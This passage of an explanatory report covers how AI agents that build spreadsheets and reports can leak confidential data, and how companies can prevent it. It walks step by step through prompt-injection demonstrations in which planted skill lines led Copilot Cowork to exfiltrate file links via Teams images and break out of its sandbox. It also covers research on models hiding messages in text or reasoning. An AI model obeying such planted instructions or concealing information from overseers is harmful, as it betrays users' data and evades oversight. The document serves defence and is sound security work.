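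Another experiment makes the models look less capable. Tailor and colleagues edited texts so that the hidden message changed by one character. In 44 of 58 cases Gemini still answered with the original message, and it gave the new one in only four. It probably guessed a likely word instead of reading each letter. That would not work for a random password, which is useless if one character is wrong.

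Training can make models better at hiding messages. *StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tested whether models could learn 18 known schemes from examples. They learned well when a scheme relied on individual word choices, and on two such schemes only 0.2% to 3.2% of the hidden bits were wrong. They were much less reliable when a scheme depended on the structure of the text, and training failed on several others. Small and medium-sized models often did as well as large ones on the learnable schemes.

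### Would a model do it unasked?

The tests above measure ability, because researchers supplied the rule or the training. Some evidence suggests that models can also hide messages without being asked. *Steganography in Large Language Models* showed in an experiment that models can develop hidden signalling as an indirect result of training pressure.

AI companies have looked for similar concealment in the reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, although the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with a method much like an active warden's. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the company's report, explains that researchers retrained the model on either its original reasoning or a paraphrase. The two versions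 performed almost equally well on mathematics, solving about 86% of problems on the first attempt. Paraphrasing should have destroyed any information hidden in the original wording, so the score should have dropped if the model relied on such information.

These results are reassuring about reasoning, but neither company tested spreadsheets or reports. The lack of a public case involving an office file is also weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than it would be for hidden sheets, which are eventually found when someone opens them. A successful steganographic message may never be found, and few companies look for one.

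### Is it worth worrying about?

One view is that the risk is remote compared with plain leaks like that of the Northern Ireland police workbook. An attacker who can still use hidden sheets or web requests, which require no secret rule, has little reason to settle for a 38-byte hidden message.

The opposing view is that the risk will grow as models improve and companies close the easier routes. Once a company removes hidden sheets and blocks external references, the visible content is the remaining route. Metere points out that lists of approved destinations and scanners for sensitive words will both let through a message that goes to a permitted recipient and looks ordinary. Agents also produce many files, so small leaks can add up.

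The first view is the more convincing guide to what companies should fix now. The second is plausible, but *StegoBench* gives reason not to assume that every larger model will be better at hiding messages. Short secrets are the exception, since a single report has room for a password or an encryption key. An agent can't hide a secret it has never seen, and one that writes reports for outsiders rarely needs to read passwords or keys.

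## What can the makers of an agent do before the file exists?

The makers of an agent can lower the risk of a leak before the file exists by restricting what the agent writes into it, having fixed code build it, cutting that code off from the network, keeping untrusted material away from confidential data, or tracking where each piece of data came from. Each of these measures makes the agent less useful.

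### Restricting functions and references

The most direct measure is a program that checks every formula and external reference before an agent writes it, and either blocks those that can reach the network or shows them to the user first. The program needs a list of what to look for. Anthropic publishes a list for Claude for Excel, and in February 2026 that list covered seven families of functions.

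Such a list has to be kept up to date, and Anthropic has already extended its first version. The list covers only functions, so it does not include linked pictures or links to other workbooks. It also omits the function that creates a hyperlink, although server software may follow a link without a click, as perhaps happened in *ReLeak*.

A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of banned ones. If an agent may write sums, averages and lookups but needs permission for everything else, it can't use a dangerous function that its makers overlooked. The user loses live share prices and exchange rates, but this often doesn't matter in a client report, since the figures shouldn't change after someone has checked them.

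Flagging a function instead of refusing it keeps it available but takes up the user's attention. Anthropic's list includes INDIRECT, which builds a cell reference from text. INDIRECT can't contact a web server by itself and is common in ordinary financial models, so an analyst may see many harmless warnings and start clicking through them without reading them.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google divide the work between software and user differently:

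| Product | What the company blocks | When the software warns or asks | What the company leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel | No listed function, though the add-in doesn't support macros | Before it uses a listed function or overwrites data | Keeping out untrusted spreadsheets, reviewing changes |
| ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets | Writing Apps Script code, since May 2026 | No documented warning for particular functions | Checking formulas and changed cells |
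| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Reading encrypted files | Before it sends, posts, schedules or writes files, with exceptions | Judging each request, checking custom instructions |
| Google Sheets | Import and image functions, until an editor allows them | When someone first adds such a function | Deciding whether to allow access |

OpenAI advises users to ask for a plan before a large edit and to work on a copy of an important file. These steps protect against mistakes but not leaks, since a formula in the copy can send out the same figures. OpenAI also asks developers of connected apps to mark tools intended for spreadsheets as read-only, and may hide unmarked tools. But a read-only tool can still leak data. A web search, for example, sends its search terms to a third party. Anthropic found in tests that attackers could manipulate Claude into leaking data this way.

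Google's protection is part of the spreadsheet program, so until an editor allows access, it should apply no matter who writes the formula, including an agent whose makers never considered the problem.

### Is the user's approval a good safeguard?

Copilot Cowork creates office files, sends emails and posts messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, all with the user's own permissions. Microsoft's *Application card* calls user approval its "primary safety mechanism". In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* documented a demonstration that got around it:

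1. A user with financial and personal data in Microsoft's cloud storage uploaded a skill, which is a file of reusable instructions for the agent. Five of its 81 lines were malicious.
2. The user asked Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork loaded the skill.
3. Following the planted lines, Cowork obtained download links for the user's files. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in.
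4. Cowork posted a Teams message to the user. It contained images from the attacker's server, with the download links in their addresses.
5. The user opened the message, Teams requested the images, and the attacker received the links.

At the time, Microsoft told users that Cowork asked for permission before sending an email or posting a Teams message. In practice, it didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and users had no setting to change this. Images in a message can contact any server, so the message can leak data even when the user is its only recipient. Users couldn't have found the problem in Cowork's activity log, since the log didn't show the message's content.

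The attack worked in all five trials, though that is a small sample. The user's exact wording made no difference as long as Cowork loaded the skill. Claude Opus 4.7 alone leaked more documents than the automatic setting, which switched between it and a smaller, less capable model, because Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly for recent work.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have replied in public. PromptArmor, which treated the problem as a design risk, not a bug, reports no fix. Microsoft's August 2026 help page, *Get started with Cowork*, says that actions involving other people need approval, which is consistent with the exception for messages to oneself. The page warns that hidden instructions can deceive Copilot, then tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." Holding users responsible is hard to defend in this case, because Cowork didn't ask them to approve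 anything.

*When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes another demonstration, from a conference talk, that exploited a similar assumption about files. An attacker who already had access to a fictional executive's OneDrive replaced one of her skills. When she next ran it, Cowork delivered her usual newsletter summary but also saved a file containing passwords and a credit card number from her private emails. In its reasoning, the agent treated this as safe because the file went only to her own OneDrive, but the attacker could read it there. The speaker said that the method worked for about two months and that building the skill took a lot of trial and error.

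Even when Cowork asks for approval, the user can tell it not to ask again during the same conversation, or can approve all pending actions at once. For scheduled tasks, Microsoft says Copilot may collect approvals during setup, so the user agrees before the content exists. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises companies to forbid the "Don't ask again" option for sending messages and changing files. This prevents users from turning off later requests for those actions, but it increases the number of requests, and people who see many requests read each one less carefully.

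Asking users for approval is more useful when the software asks rarely and they can answer the question. An account manager at the freight company can't easily judge a formula, but he can judge a warning that a report for one client contains data on forty others. The software can only give that warning if it has a record of where the data came from.

### Letting fixed code build the file

An agent that writes its own file-building program can put anything anywhere in the file. Its makers can instead have programmers write that program once and let the agent fill in a form. For the freight company's quarterly report, the form might contain a table of shipments, a few totals and a paragraph of commentary. The fixed code checks these values, starts a new workbook, embeds a stored copy of the logo and writes the totals as plain numbers. The workbook has no hidden sheet, stored pivot rows or linked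 picture, because the code has no instructions for making them.

The code must treat everything the agent supplies as data. The Python libraries openpyxl and XlsxWriter normally turn text that begins with an equals sign into a formula, so an attacker could use the commentary to get a network formula into the workbook. To prevent this formula injection, developers have to store such values explicitly as text. They also need to limit the length and type of each value, or an agent could put the whole client list into a field meant for a reference number.

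Like Lampson's rigid bill, such a form leaves little room for extra information. Most of that room is in the commentary, which could simply name another client and its rate, so someone still has to read it.

This approach is less flexible, since every new column or chart needs a programmer. That is acceptable for monthly reports and invoices, whose structure stays the same, but not for a one-off pitch to a new client. As a compromise, the makers can give the agent a few approved building blocks, such as a table, a paragraph, a chart drawn as a picture and an embedded image. The agent can arrange them freely but can't add an external reference or a second sheet.

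### Running file code without a network

If an agent writes its own code, a sandbox without network access should stop that code from sending data while it runs. The agent then can't install a missing package or look up today's exchange rate, so its makers have to supply these in advance. Keeping the sandbox closed is hard because it still needs a way to receive files and hand over the finished report.

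PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* shows how attackers can misuse that connection through a flaw unrelated to the approval exception. Cowork's sandbox was meant to block network access, but a service outside the sandbox copied files in and out and accepted a web address as a file's location. In the demonstration, a script bundled with a skill made this service contact the researchers' server, fetch commands and send back the results. The researchers could use Cowork's own tools to read emails, stored files and chat history. Pressing the stop button didn't end processes already running in the background.

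PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed eight weeks later that it had mitigated the problem. AIAIAI.FYI notes that a documented block on outbound traffic also failed in *ReLeak*. A company that builds its own agent should therefore test the sandbox from inside, with code that tries every available service, before relying on it.

The Cowork flaw was serious because the sandbox had access to the user's mailbox and files. Code that builds a report needs only that report's data. If the agent's makers copy just that data into the sandbox and connect no other tools, an attacker who breaks out has far less to take.

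### Keeping untrusted material apart

Prompt injection leaks data when an agent handles planted text and confidential data in the same session, as happened in the Claude for Excel demonstration. A separate agent with no access to the financial model could have read the pasted industry figures first and passed on only the growth rates as numbers, which cannot contain instructions in plain English.

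This adds a step and works only when the user needs something simple from the outside material. An agent that has to follow a supplier's template, for example, must read the template's text. Anthropic leaves the separation to users and counts downloaded templates, vendor files, collaborative documents and data imports as untrusted. Much of what a finance team works with falls into these categories.

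Files that a company made itself can be untrusted too, because an agent's output is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy thing the agent read. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, describes a researcher's demonstration with a Word document containing hidden instructions. Copilot altered the report it was writing and copied the instructions into the finished file, which could pass them to the next document. By the end of July 2026, Microsoft had made two fixes without closing the underlying flaw.

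Administrators can also keep confidential data out of the agent's reach. PromptArmor's guide to Cowork recommends Microsoft settings that limit a site to a named group or exclude its content from Copilot. Another setting blocks downloads, which would have prevented Cowork from obtaining the links in the May demonstration. But it also stops employees from printing the files or opening them in Word or Excel, so few finance teams could accept it. The guide also recommends that an administrator review every custom skill, because Microsoft doesn't validate them. Reviewing skills disrupts work less, but the reviewer has to notice five bad lines among 81.

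### Tracking where data came from

Software can track this separation automatically. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that attaches two labels to each piece of data. One label records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Ordinary code updates the labels and checks them before the agent acts, so planted text can't override the rules.

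When an agent combines several sources, the result is untrusted if any of them was. Its permitted readers are the people who could read all the sources:

readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

Suppose only staff may read the freight company's internal workbook, while staff and the furniture maker may read the furniture maker's shipment records. A report based on both sources is for staff only, so a strict rule would stop the agent from emailing it to the furniture maker. The agent could still email a report based only on the shipment records.

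This works only if the labels are fine enough. In their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled each field of a list or record separately, but not the parts of a field. If a tracker gives a whole workbook one label, a report that uses a single harmless row gets the same restrictions as the client list in that workbook. To avoid this, someone would have to label the rows or columns separately, or split the workbook.

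FIDES is also designed to keep untrusted text away from the main model. It replaces the text with a placeholder, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the text itself. If the task requires information from the text, the main model can query a second model that has no tools, and can limit the output to a fixed form such as yes or no.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

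| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES. These totals exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had misjudged, including three counted against FIDES. With the checks switched off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, so its security depends on the checks, not just the placeholders.

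FIDES greatly reduced the number of tasks completed, especially in banking, where it completed about half as many as the unprotected agent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the session untrusted, and FIDES then blocks the payment. An agent that fills in a client's questionnaire could have the same problem, because the questionnaire determines which documents it has to look up. A stronger model made the drop smaller in some areas. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

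None of these tasks involved building a spreadsheet or slide deck, so the percentages are only a rough guide to office files. FIDES also doesn't prevent planted text from changing a summary's content, as long as the text doesn't change where the data goes.

### Successors and remaining gaps

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent makes FIDES look worse than it is, because real agents without such checks have to keep asking for approval. Its successor to FIDES, PRUDENTIA, gives the agent the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, so that if an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and cut the number of approvals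 by a factor of up to 1.9. But a user may vouch for a document without seeing the white text in it.

Other 2026 designs change or extend the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules within one system, along with another defence. Rules based on the data's origin allowed 62.5% of tasks, against 33.2% for FIDES's rules. *SPA* (2026) covers sessions with several requests, and its planning model sees only the structure and description of stored data. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups such systems with CaMeL, a 2025 design that separates the agent's plan from the data it reads.

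Microsoft now offers FIDES to developers as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents, as *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May. Hiding untrusted text requires calls to a second model, and the main agent has to work from summaries. A more serious weakness is that the toolkit treats any source without a label as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a folder of client contracts, the toolkit treats them as documents anyone may read. Microsoft is considering stricter defaults.

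A second Microsoft publication, *Information-flow control*, suggests treating links to unapproved servers as public channels. Applied to office files, this rule would prevent an agent that had read confidential data from writing an outside address into a workbook unless the server was on an approved list. It would have stopped the image formulas in the attacks on Claude for Excel and Ramp, even if nobody had recognised the planted text.

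Careless leaks are harder to stop with the published rules. Both PRUDENTIA and an example in Microsoft's article let an agent send restricted data if it has read only trusted material, on the assumption that the user wanted this. The freight company's internal workbook is trusted, so an agent that left the client list in a report by mistake could still email the report. A company that wants to prevent such leaks has to check every time whether the recipients are allowed to see the data, and accept more interruptions.

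*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a smaller gap in FIDES, which doesn't track what an agent's choices reveal. A reader might therefore learn a secret from whether the agent included a certain section.

The labels also have to reach the person who sends the file. Microsoft's prototypes store them in the messages between an agent and its tools, not in the workbook, so the account manager who downloads the report and emails it gets no warning from them.

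## How is a file cleaned before it leaves?

A company can clean an office file by deleting known risky items, replacing formulas and links with fixed values, building a new file from approved content, or turning the pages into pictures. Each method generally protects more than the one before it, but lets the recipient do less with the file. All four work on the file itself, so the company doesn't need to know which agent made it or where its data came from.

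### Removing known items

Document Inspector is built into Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The user chooses which kinds of hidden content to look for, reads the results, and clicks a button to remove each kind. When Microsoft extended the tool in 2014, Kraynak, a program manager for Office, explained that it removes some items but only alerts the user to others. The table lists the main items from Microsoft's current documentation.

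| Program | Removes | Reports but can't remove | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | Hidden sheets, most hidden rows and columns, author and other properties | Stored pivot rows, links to other workbooks, embedded files, macros, filters | Pictures and charts in hidden columns, objects underneath other objects |
| PowerPoint | Text in speaker notes, comments, most objects beyond the slide's edge | Embedded files, macros | Pictures in speaker notes, animated objects beyond the slide's edge, objects underneath other objects |
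| Word | Comments, tracked changes, text formatted as hidden, template name | None listed | White text on a white background, objects underneath other objects |

Microsoft doesn't remove the items in the third column because doing so might stop the file from working. That is reasonable while someone is still using a pivot table. But in the freight company's report, the stored pivot rows cover every client, and the account manager might assume that the tool had removed them.

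Document Inspector would remove the author's name and the hidden client list. If formulas on the visible sheet used that list, they would then show errors. The linked logo would probably remain, since Microsoft's list of what the tool finds in Excel files includes links to other workbooks but not pictures loaded from the web. The tool probably would not have prevented the Northern Ireland police breach, because the sheet with the staff list was out of view but not marked as hidden.

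Cleaning can also expose hidden data. If a hidden row or column belongs to a pivot table or a table header, Document Inspector unhides it instead of removing it, so someone has to check the visible sheet again afterwards. The tool also deletes the workbook's stored location, but Excel can add it back once somebody closes and reopens the file. It is therefore best to clean a copy, as Microsoft recommends, and send it without further editing.

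Document Inspector is part of the Office programs, so an agent that builds a workbook with a Python library in a sandbox normally can't run it. A person or another program has to run it later. According to Microsoft's *Use the Document Inspector*, developers can extend the tool, so a company could add its own check for client names.

### Replacing formulas and links with fixed values

Replacing a formula with a plain value stops it from sending a request. The usual way to do this in Excel is to copy the visible table and paste only its values into a new workbook. The new workbook won't contain the hidden sheet, the stored pivot rows or any links to other files.

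The new workbook can still contain more than the page shows. When someone copies a block of cells, Excel includes manually hidden rows unless the user selects only the visible cells. It also copies the full value of a number, so a cell that shows a margin of 14% might contain 14.3827%. To remove the extra digits, the user has to round the number itself rather than change how it is displayed. Excel also normally records whoever creates the new workbook as its author, so the account manager's name would replace the first employee's.

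If someone opens the agent's workbook in Excel to copy the values, Excel could calculate a network formula and send out data before they are copied. A program can avoid this by reading the results that an .xlsx file stores next to its formulas. However, the Python libraries that agents use don't calculate formulas. A workbook written with openpyxl has no stored results until a spreadsheet program calculates it, and XlsxWriter stores a zero for each formula unless the agent's code supplies a result. Automatically replacing formulas with their stored results could give the client a report full of blanks or zeros. To prevent this, the agent's code can work out the figures and write them as plain numbers, or a spreadsheet program can calculate them on a computer with no network access.

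Scripts that edit the archive directly can leave data behind. If a script deletes only the hidden sheet's part, the other clients' names stay in the table of text that all the sheets share. The script has to rebuild that table too.

Fixed values suit a quarterly report but are a poor choice for a financial model, because the recipient can't change an assumption or see how the author reached a figure.

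### Content disarm and reconstruction

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) builds a new file from the parts of the old one that a company allows. Security firms promote it mainly as protection against malware in incoming files, but it can also clean outgoing ones. For the freight company's report, it could work as follows:

1. **Parse.** The software opens the archive, follows its relationships and identifies each part. If it can't make sense of the file, it rejects it.
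2. **Check.** It compares what it found with a list of allowed elements. The company's list permits visible sheets, text, numbers, basic formatting and embedded pictures. It doesn't permit hidden sheets, stored pivot rows or external references.
3. **Extract.** It copies the allowed content into a simple structure, such as a list of cells with their positions and values. The pivot table's visible figures become plain numbers. If the workbook contains another file, the software takes that apart in the same way or leaves it out.
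4. **Rebuild.** A separate program writes a new workbook from this list. It creates new properties and a new table of text, so the employee's name and the other clients' names don't carry over. It inserts an approved copy of the logo that the company keeps for this purpose.
5. **Verify.** Another check confirms that the new workbook has one sheet, no external references and no unexpected parts. If the check fails, the software doesn't release the file.

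The software must not download the logo from the address in the workbook, because downloading it would send the request the company wants to prevent.

Some products verify the data before they build the new file. Everfox sells such products, and its brochure *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes a device with two servers and a hardware checker between them. The first server extracts the content, the checker verifies its simple structure, and the second server builds the new file. Even if a malicious file took over the first server, it could pass only correctly structured data to the second. The hardware checker protects the software that builds the file, while a check at the end catches that software's mistakes. The freight company could reasonably do without special hardware, since its main problem is forgotten data, but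 the final check costs little.

Everfox says in its brochure that extraction removes redundant data, including data in areas of a format that neither a reviewer nor a content scanner can see. It also acknowledges that the extraction and building software, by design, doesn't detect extra data that someone may be smuggling out, because the software copies what it classifies as valid without evaluating what the content means.

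How well CDR cleans an outgoing file depends largely on which content the product treats as valid. A product set up to remove macros might leave the hidden client list intact in the rebuilt file. Before relying on CDR, a company has to find out what its product does with hidden sheets, pivot rows, speaker notes, tracked changes and image descriptions.

### Why list what is allowed?

Like a list of allowed functions, a list of allowed elements is safer because it also excludes whatever its makers overlooked. This matters for Office files because Microsoft keeps adding features.

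For example, Microsoft's documentation says that newer versions of PowerPoint store data about who edited a shared presentation and when. Document Inspector in older versions doesn't find this data, because PowerPoint didn't yet store it when those versions were written. A CDR tool of the same age would remove the data if its list allowed only slides, text and pictures.

Lists of forbidden items also tend to grow. Lagadec warned in *OpenDocument and Open XML security (OpenOffice.org and MS Office 2007)* that attackers could hide malware in the new formats using macros, scripts and embedded objects, much as they had in the old ones. A filter might begin with those features and later add linked templates, unusual links and network formulas. Everfox points out that such a filter becomes hard to test, and that an attacker may find a flaw in how it handles an invalid file. CDR software also has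 to parse complicated files, so it has the same weakness unless the company isolates the part that reads them.

If the allowed list permits custom properties of any length, an agent could still put the whole client list in one. The US National Security Agency recommends checking XML that crosses between networks against a schema, a formal description of the permitted structure and values. The agency notes that this schema may need to be stricter than the one used inside a single network, and that a badly written schema can undermine even a well-designed system. The official OOXML schema would be too loose for the freight company, because it permits a workbook with a hidden sheet and a linked logo.

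Omissions from an allowed list are also easier to notice than omissions from a forbidden list. If an allowed list leaves out a new type of chart, the client complains that the chart is missing and the company can fix the list. But when data is hidden in a new place that a forbidden list doesn't cover, it leaves the company and probably nobody notices.

### Guidance from secret networks

Governments have faced a similar problem for decades, because officials sometimes need to move a file from a secret network to a less secret one. Their guidance is stricter than most companies need, but much of it applies to ordinary office files.

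The NSA published inspection and sanitization guidance for Office 2007 and OOXML in June 2010, and a companion guide for Office 2003 two months later. Both are for developers of cleaning software. The OOXML guide goes through the format's constructs because, as the NSA explains, programs such as Word can store arbitrary data in a file. Guides to other formats, including PDF, cover hidden data, accidental disclosure and attacks separately. The Office guides are a useful starting point, but they date from 2010 and don't cover features Microsoft added later, such as Excel's IMAGE function.

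The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed separate patterns for importing and exporting data. Its approach to imports, which CDR vendors such as Glasswall cite, was to transform a file into a simpler form and then verify it. Cleaning isn't enough for exports because, as the consultancy Logiq points out, "a technically clean file can still be an unacceptable export", for instance if it contains sensitive content or material that the person requesting the export isn't authorised to release. One of the NCSC's 13 older security principles covers exports. Under it, organisations should send as little data as possible, limit who can send it, and tie each authorisation to the data it covers. If someone edits the freight company's report after the manager approved it, the approval should no longer count.

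The NCSC replaced those principles with six new ones in May 2026 and no longer recommends the old ones for new designs, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the centre is also retiring the import and export patterns and will replace them over time. A product advertised as complying with the 13 principles is therefore being held to an older standard, although transforming and verifying files is still a sound method.

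NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says that no single device between two networks can eliminate risk. The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks from capable opponents and would suffer great harm if one succeeded. That may include a defence supplier but probably not a freight company sending quarterly reports.

The most detailed public checklist is control AC-4, on information flow, in the US standards agency NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. The basic control requires a system to enforce rules about where information may go. Optional enhancements add specific measures, several of which correspond to steps in CDR:

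| AC-4 enhancement | What it asks for | In the freight company's report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Limits on data embedded in other data | No workbook inside a chart |
| 13 | Splitting information into parts that rules can check | Separate checks for sheets, pictures and properties |
| 14 | Filters that require fully listed formats | A list of allowed elements |
| 15 | A search for information that must not leave | A check for other clients' names |
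| 19 | Filters for metadata | No employee names or internal paths |
| 24 | Converting data to an internal standard form and regenerating it | Extracting the cells and building a new workbook |
| 31 | Preventing the transfer of content that fails a check | Holding back the report |

Enhancement 24 essentially defines CDR. A company can meet it and still leak the client list if its internal form includes hidden sheets, so the other enhancements matter too.

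The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to quarantine data that fails a security check until someone reviews it and decides whether to release it. The freight company would need to do the same, since an employee facing a deadline might otherwise email the uncleaned workbook.

### How well does CDR work?

Most public evaluations of CDR concern incoming malware. They can show whether a product removes a harmful macro and whether the document still works afterwards. No public test appears to measure how much confidential data CDR leaves in outgoing office files, so a high score against malware isn't good evidence that a product would have caught the client list.

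A company could run a basic test itself by putting a different made-up word in each place that can carry data, such as a hidden sheet, a pivot table's stored rows, an embedded workbook, a speaker note, a custom property and an image description. After cleaning the files, it would unpack them and search for the words. It would also clean a sample of its real reports and count how many lost something the client needed. Both measures are necessary because a product could get a perfect result on the first by deleting everything.

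The search has to include pictures and compressed embedded files, because a word can survive there and a plain-text search wouldn't find it. The test is also worth repeating after an Office update or a change to the CDR rules.

### Flattening

Flattening turns a file into something with much less structure, such as a picture of each page, a PDF or plain text. A picture of the freight company's visible sheet can't contain a hidden sheet or a formula that Excel will calculate.

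The NSA's 2005 guidance on removing secrets from Word documents warned that releasing documents in their original format "can entail exceptional risks". It recommended deleting the secret text in Word and then converting the document to PDF. According to the NSA passage quoted in FAS's *NSA Redacting with Confidence*, the conversion alone doesn't remove all the metadata.

A PDF made from an Office file can keep links, image descriptions and the author's name, so a later NSA guide describes a separate cleaning process for PDFs, which removes hidden data and dynamic content such as scripts. A more thorough method is to turn each page into a picture and make a new PDF from the pictures. This also removes text under a black box, as long as the box completely covers the text when the software makes the picture.

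When Excel saves a sheet as CSV, a plain text format, it leaves out formatting, pictures and other sheets but includes hidden rows and columns. Anyone who opens the file can then see them, which is useful when checking the file but harmful when sending it to a client. A CSV file also brings back the risk of formula injection when the client opens it in Excel.

New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, says in its guidance that highly formatted text is less likely to contain hidden data. A table with a fixed number of columns and a permitted range for each value is therefore safer than a free-form page. Flattening a file doesn't remove confidential information in the visible text or a message hidden in the wording.

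### What remains in the example workbook

The next table shows what each method does to the freight company's report. The second method copies the visible table into a new workbook, and the third uses the CDR rules described above.

| Content | Document Inspector | Fixed values | CDR | Picture of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden client list | Removed, but formulas may break | Not copied | Removed | Not in the picture |
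| Stored pivot rows | Reported, not removed | Not copied | Removed | Not in the picture |
| Linked logo | Link probably remains | User has to insert an embedded copy | Approved copy embedded | Logo visible, no link |
| Author's name | Removed | Usually replaced by the name of whoever makes the copy | Removed | Not in the picture, but a new PDF may name someone |
| Visible figures | Remain | Remain, without formulas | Remain, without formulas | Remain, but hard to reuse |

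Every method keeps the visible figures because the client needs them, but those figures can still reveal information about other clients. If the report lists the furniture maker's 1,200 shipments as 4% of the freight company's total, the client can calculate that the total was 30,000. If only one other client uses a route, the route's total reveals that client's volume. Cleaning software won't detect these leaks unless someone has written a rule for them.

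Cleaning is also easier when the agent starts with less data. The Cabinet Office review of UK government breaches found that a common problem was weak control over one-off exports of sensitive data from databases. If the freight company gave its agent only the furniture maker's records, the client list and the other pivot rows would never enter the workbook.

### What cleaning costs

Lost formulas are the most obvious drawback, and they lead people to avoid the process. SecureIQLab, a security testing firm, notes that good CDR products provide a way to get the unprocessed document if cleaning breaks it. This is convenient for an incoming file, which the security team can inspect in isolation, but it could undo the protection for an outgoing file, because the original contains the data the company wanted to remove. The company can keep the original internally and require a separate decision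 before anyone sends it.

Cleaning a signed file invalidates its digital signature, because the signature is valid only while the signed content is unchanged. Microsoft doesn't support automatic removal of hidden information from documents that are signed, protected or access-restricted, and advises users to run Document Inspector before applying any of these. The right order is therefore to clean the file, check it and then sign it. If a supplier has already signed the document, the company has to ask for a new signature on the cleaned version or send the original uncleaned.

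Flattening can make a report unusable for blind readers. A screen reader can't read a table in a picture unless someone adds a text version, and a long image description doesn't let the reader move from cell to cell. CDR can preserve accessibility if its rules keep headings, table structure and corrected image descriptions. Public bodies with a legal duty to publish accessible documents therefore have a strong reason to prefer CDR or a carefully cleaned PDF to page images.

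Office can store a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential" or "Internal only", in a file's metadata, where other security software reads it to decide whether the file may leave. A tool that deletes all unfamiliar metadata may delete the label too, so the next scanner receives an unlabelled file. The cleaning software should read the label first, apply the company's rules, and write a suitable label into the new file. It shouldn't copy the old label by default, because a label's name can reveal a secret project.

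### Marks on AI-generated content

Some laws now require AI services to put marks in the content they generate, and cleaning tools may remove those marks as unwanted metadata. The rules in China and the European Union affect office files differently.

Since 1 September 2025, China's measures on labelling AI-generated content have required covered services to put visible labels on certain content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label marks the content as AI-generated and includes the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete or alter the labels, or to provide tools for doing so.

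The measures cover text, pictures, audio, video and virtual scenes. They don't name spreadsheets or slide decks, but a report written by an AI service contains text, so a company should assume the rules can apply. The measures mainly cover services offered to the public in China and may not cover internal tools. Removing metadata to protect clients' data doesn't look malicious in the ordinary sense, but the measures contain no explicit exception for it.

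Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

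The article's wording covers the text of a report better than a table of calculated figures. An agent that writes five pages of commentary is generating text, while one that only corrects the column widths in an employee's workbook probably falls under the editing exception. The marking duty is on the provider of the AI system. The article doesn't directly forbid a business customer from cleaning the file, though the provider's terms of use may.

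Organisations that use an AI system, called deployers, have a separate duty to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A private report to the furniture maker would probably not trigger it, but a ministry's published report could.

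A company can usually satisfy both needs by adding the mark to its list of allowed elements. The cleaning software would then check that the mark has the expected fields and lengths and write it into the new file. The mark's reference number can help the AI service trace the file, so the company should find out what the number refers to before sending the file to a client. Some marks contain a cryptographic check of the original file and stop working when CDR builds a new one, so the company needs the provider to mark the cleaned file again.

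## How can an agent's file be audited?

Auditing a file establishes what is in it, where the contents came from and who released it. Unlike cleaning, auditing doesn't change the file. The freight company needs both, because an audit would reveal the hidden client list but leave it in the report, and if the company only cleaned the report, it couldn't prove later which version it had sent.

Researchers who study spreadsheet errors use "audit" more narrowly. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) describe an audit as sampling cases to judge how well a company controls a process, and an inspection as an attempt to find every error in a spreadsheet. An outgoing file needs a full inspection, since one missed sheet can contain the entire client list. Afterwards, the company could use sampling to check whether its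 inspections work, for example by re-checking twenty released reports a month.

### Static inspection

A static inspection reads the file's archive without opening the file in Office, so no formula runs and nothing fetches a picture. For the freight company's workbook, a script could do the following:

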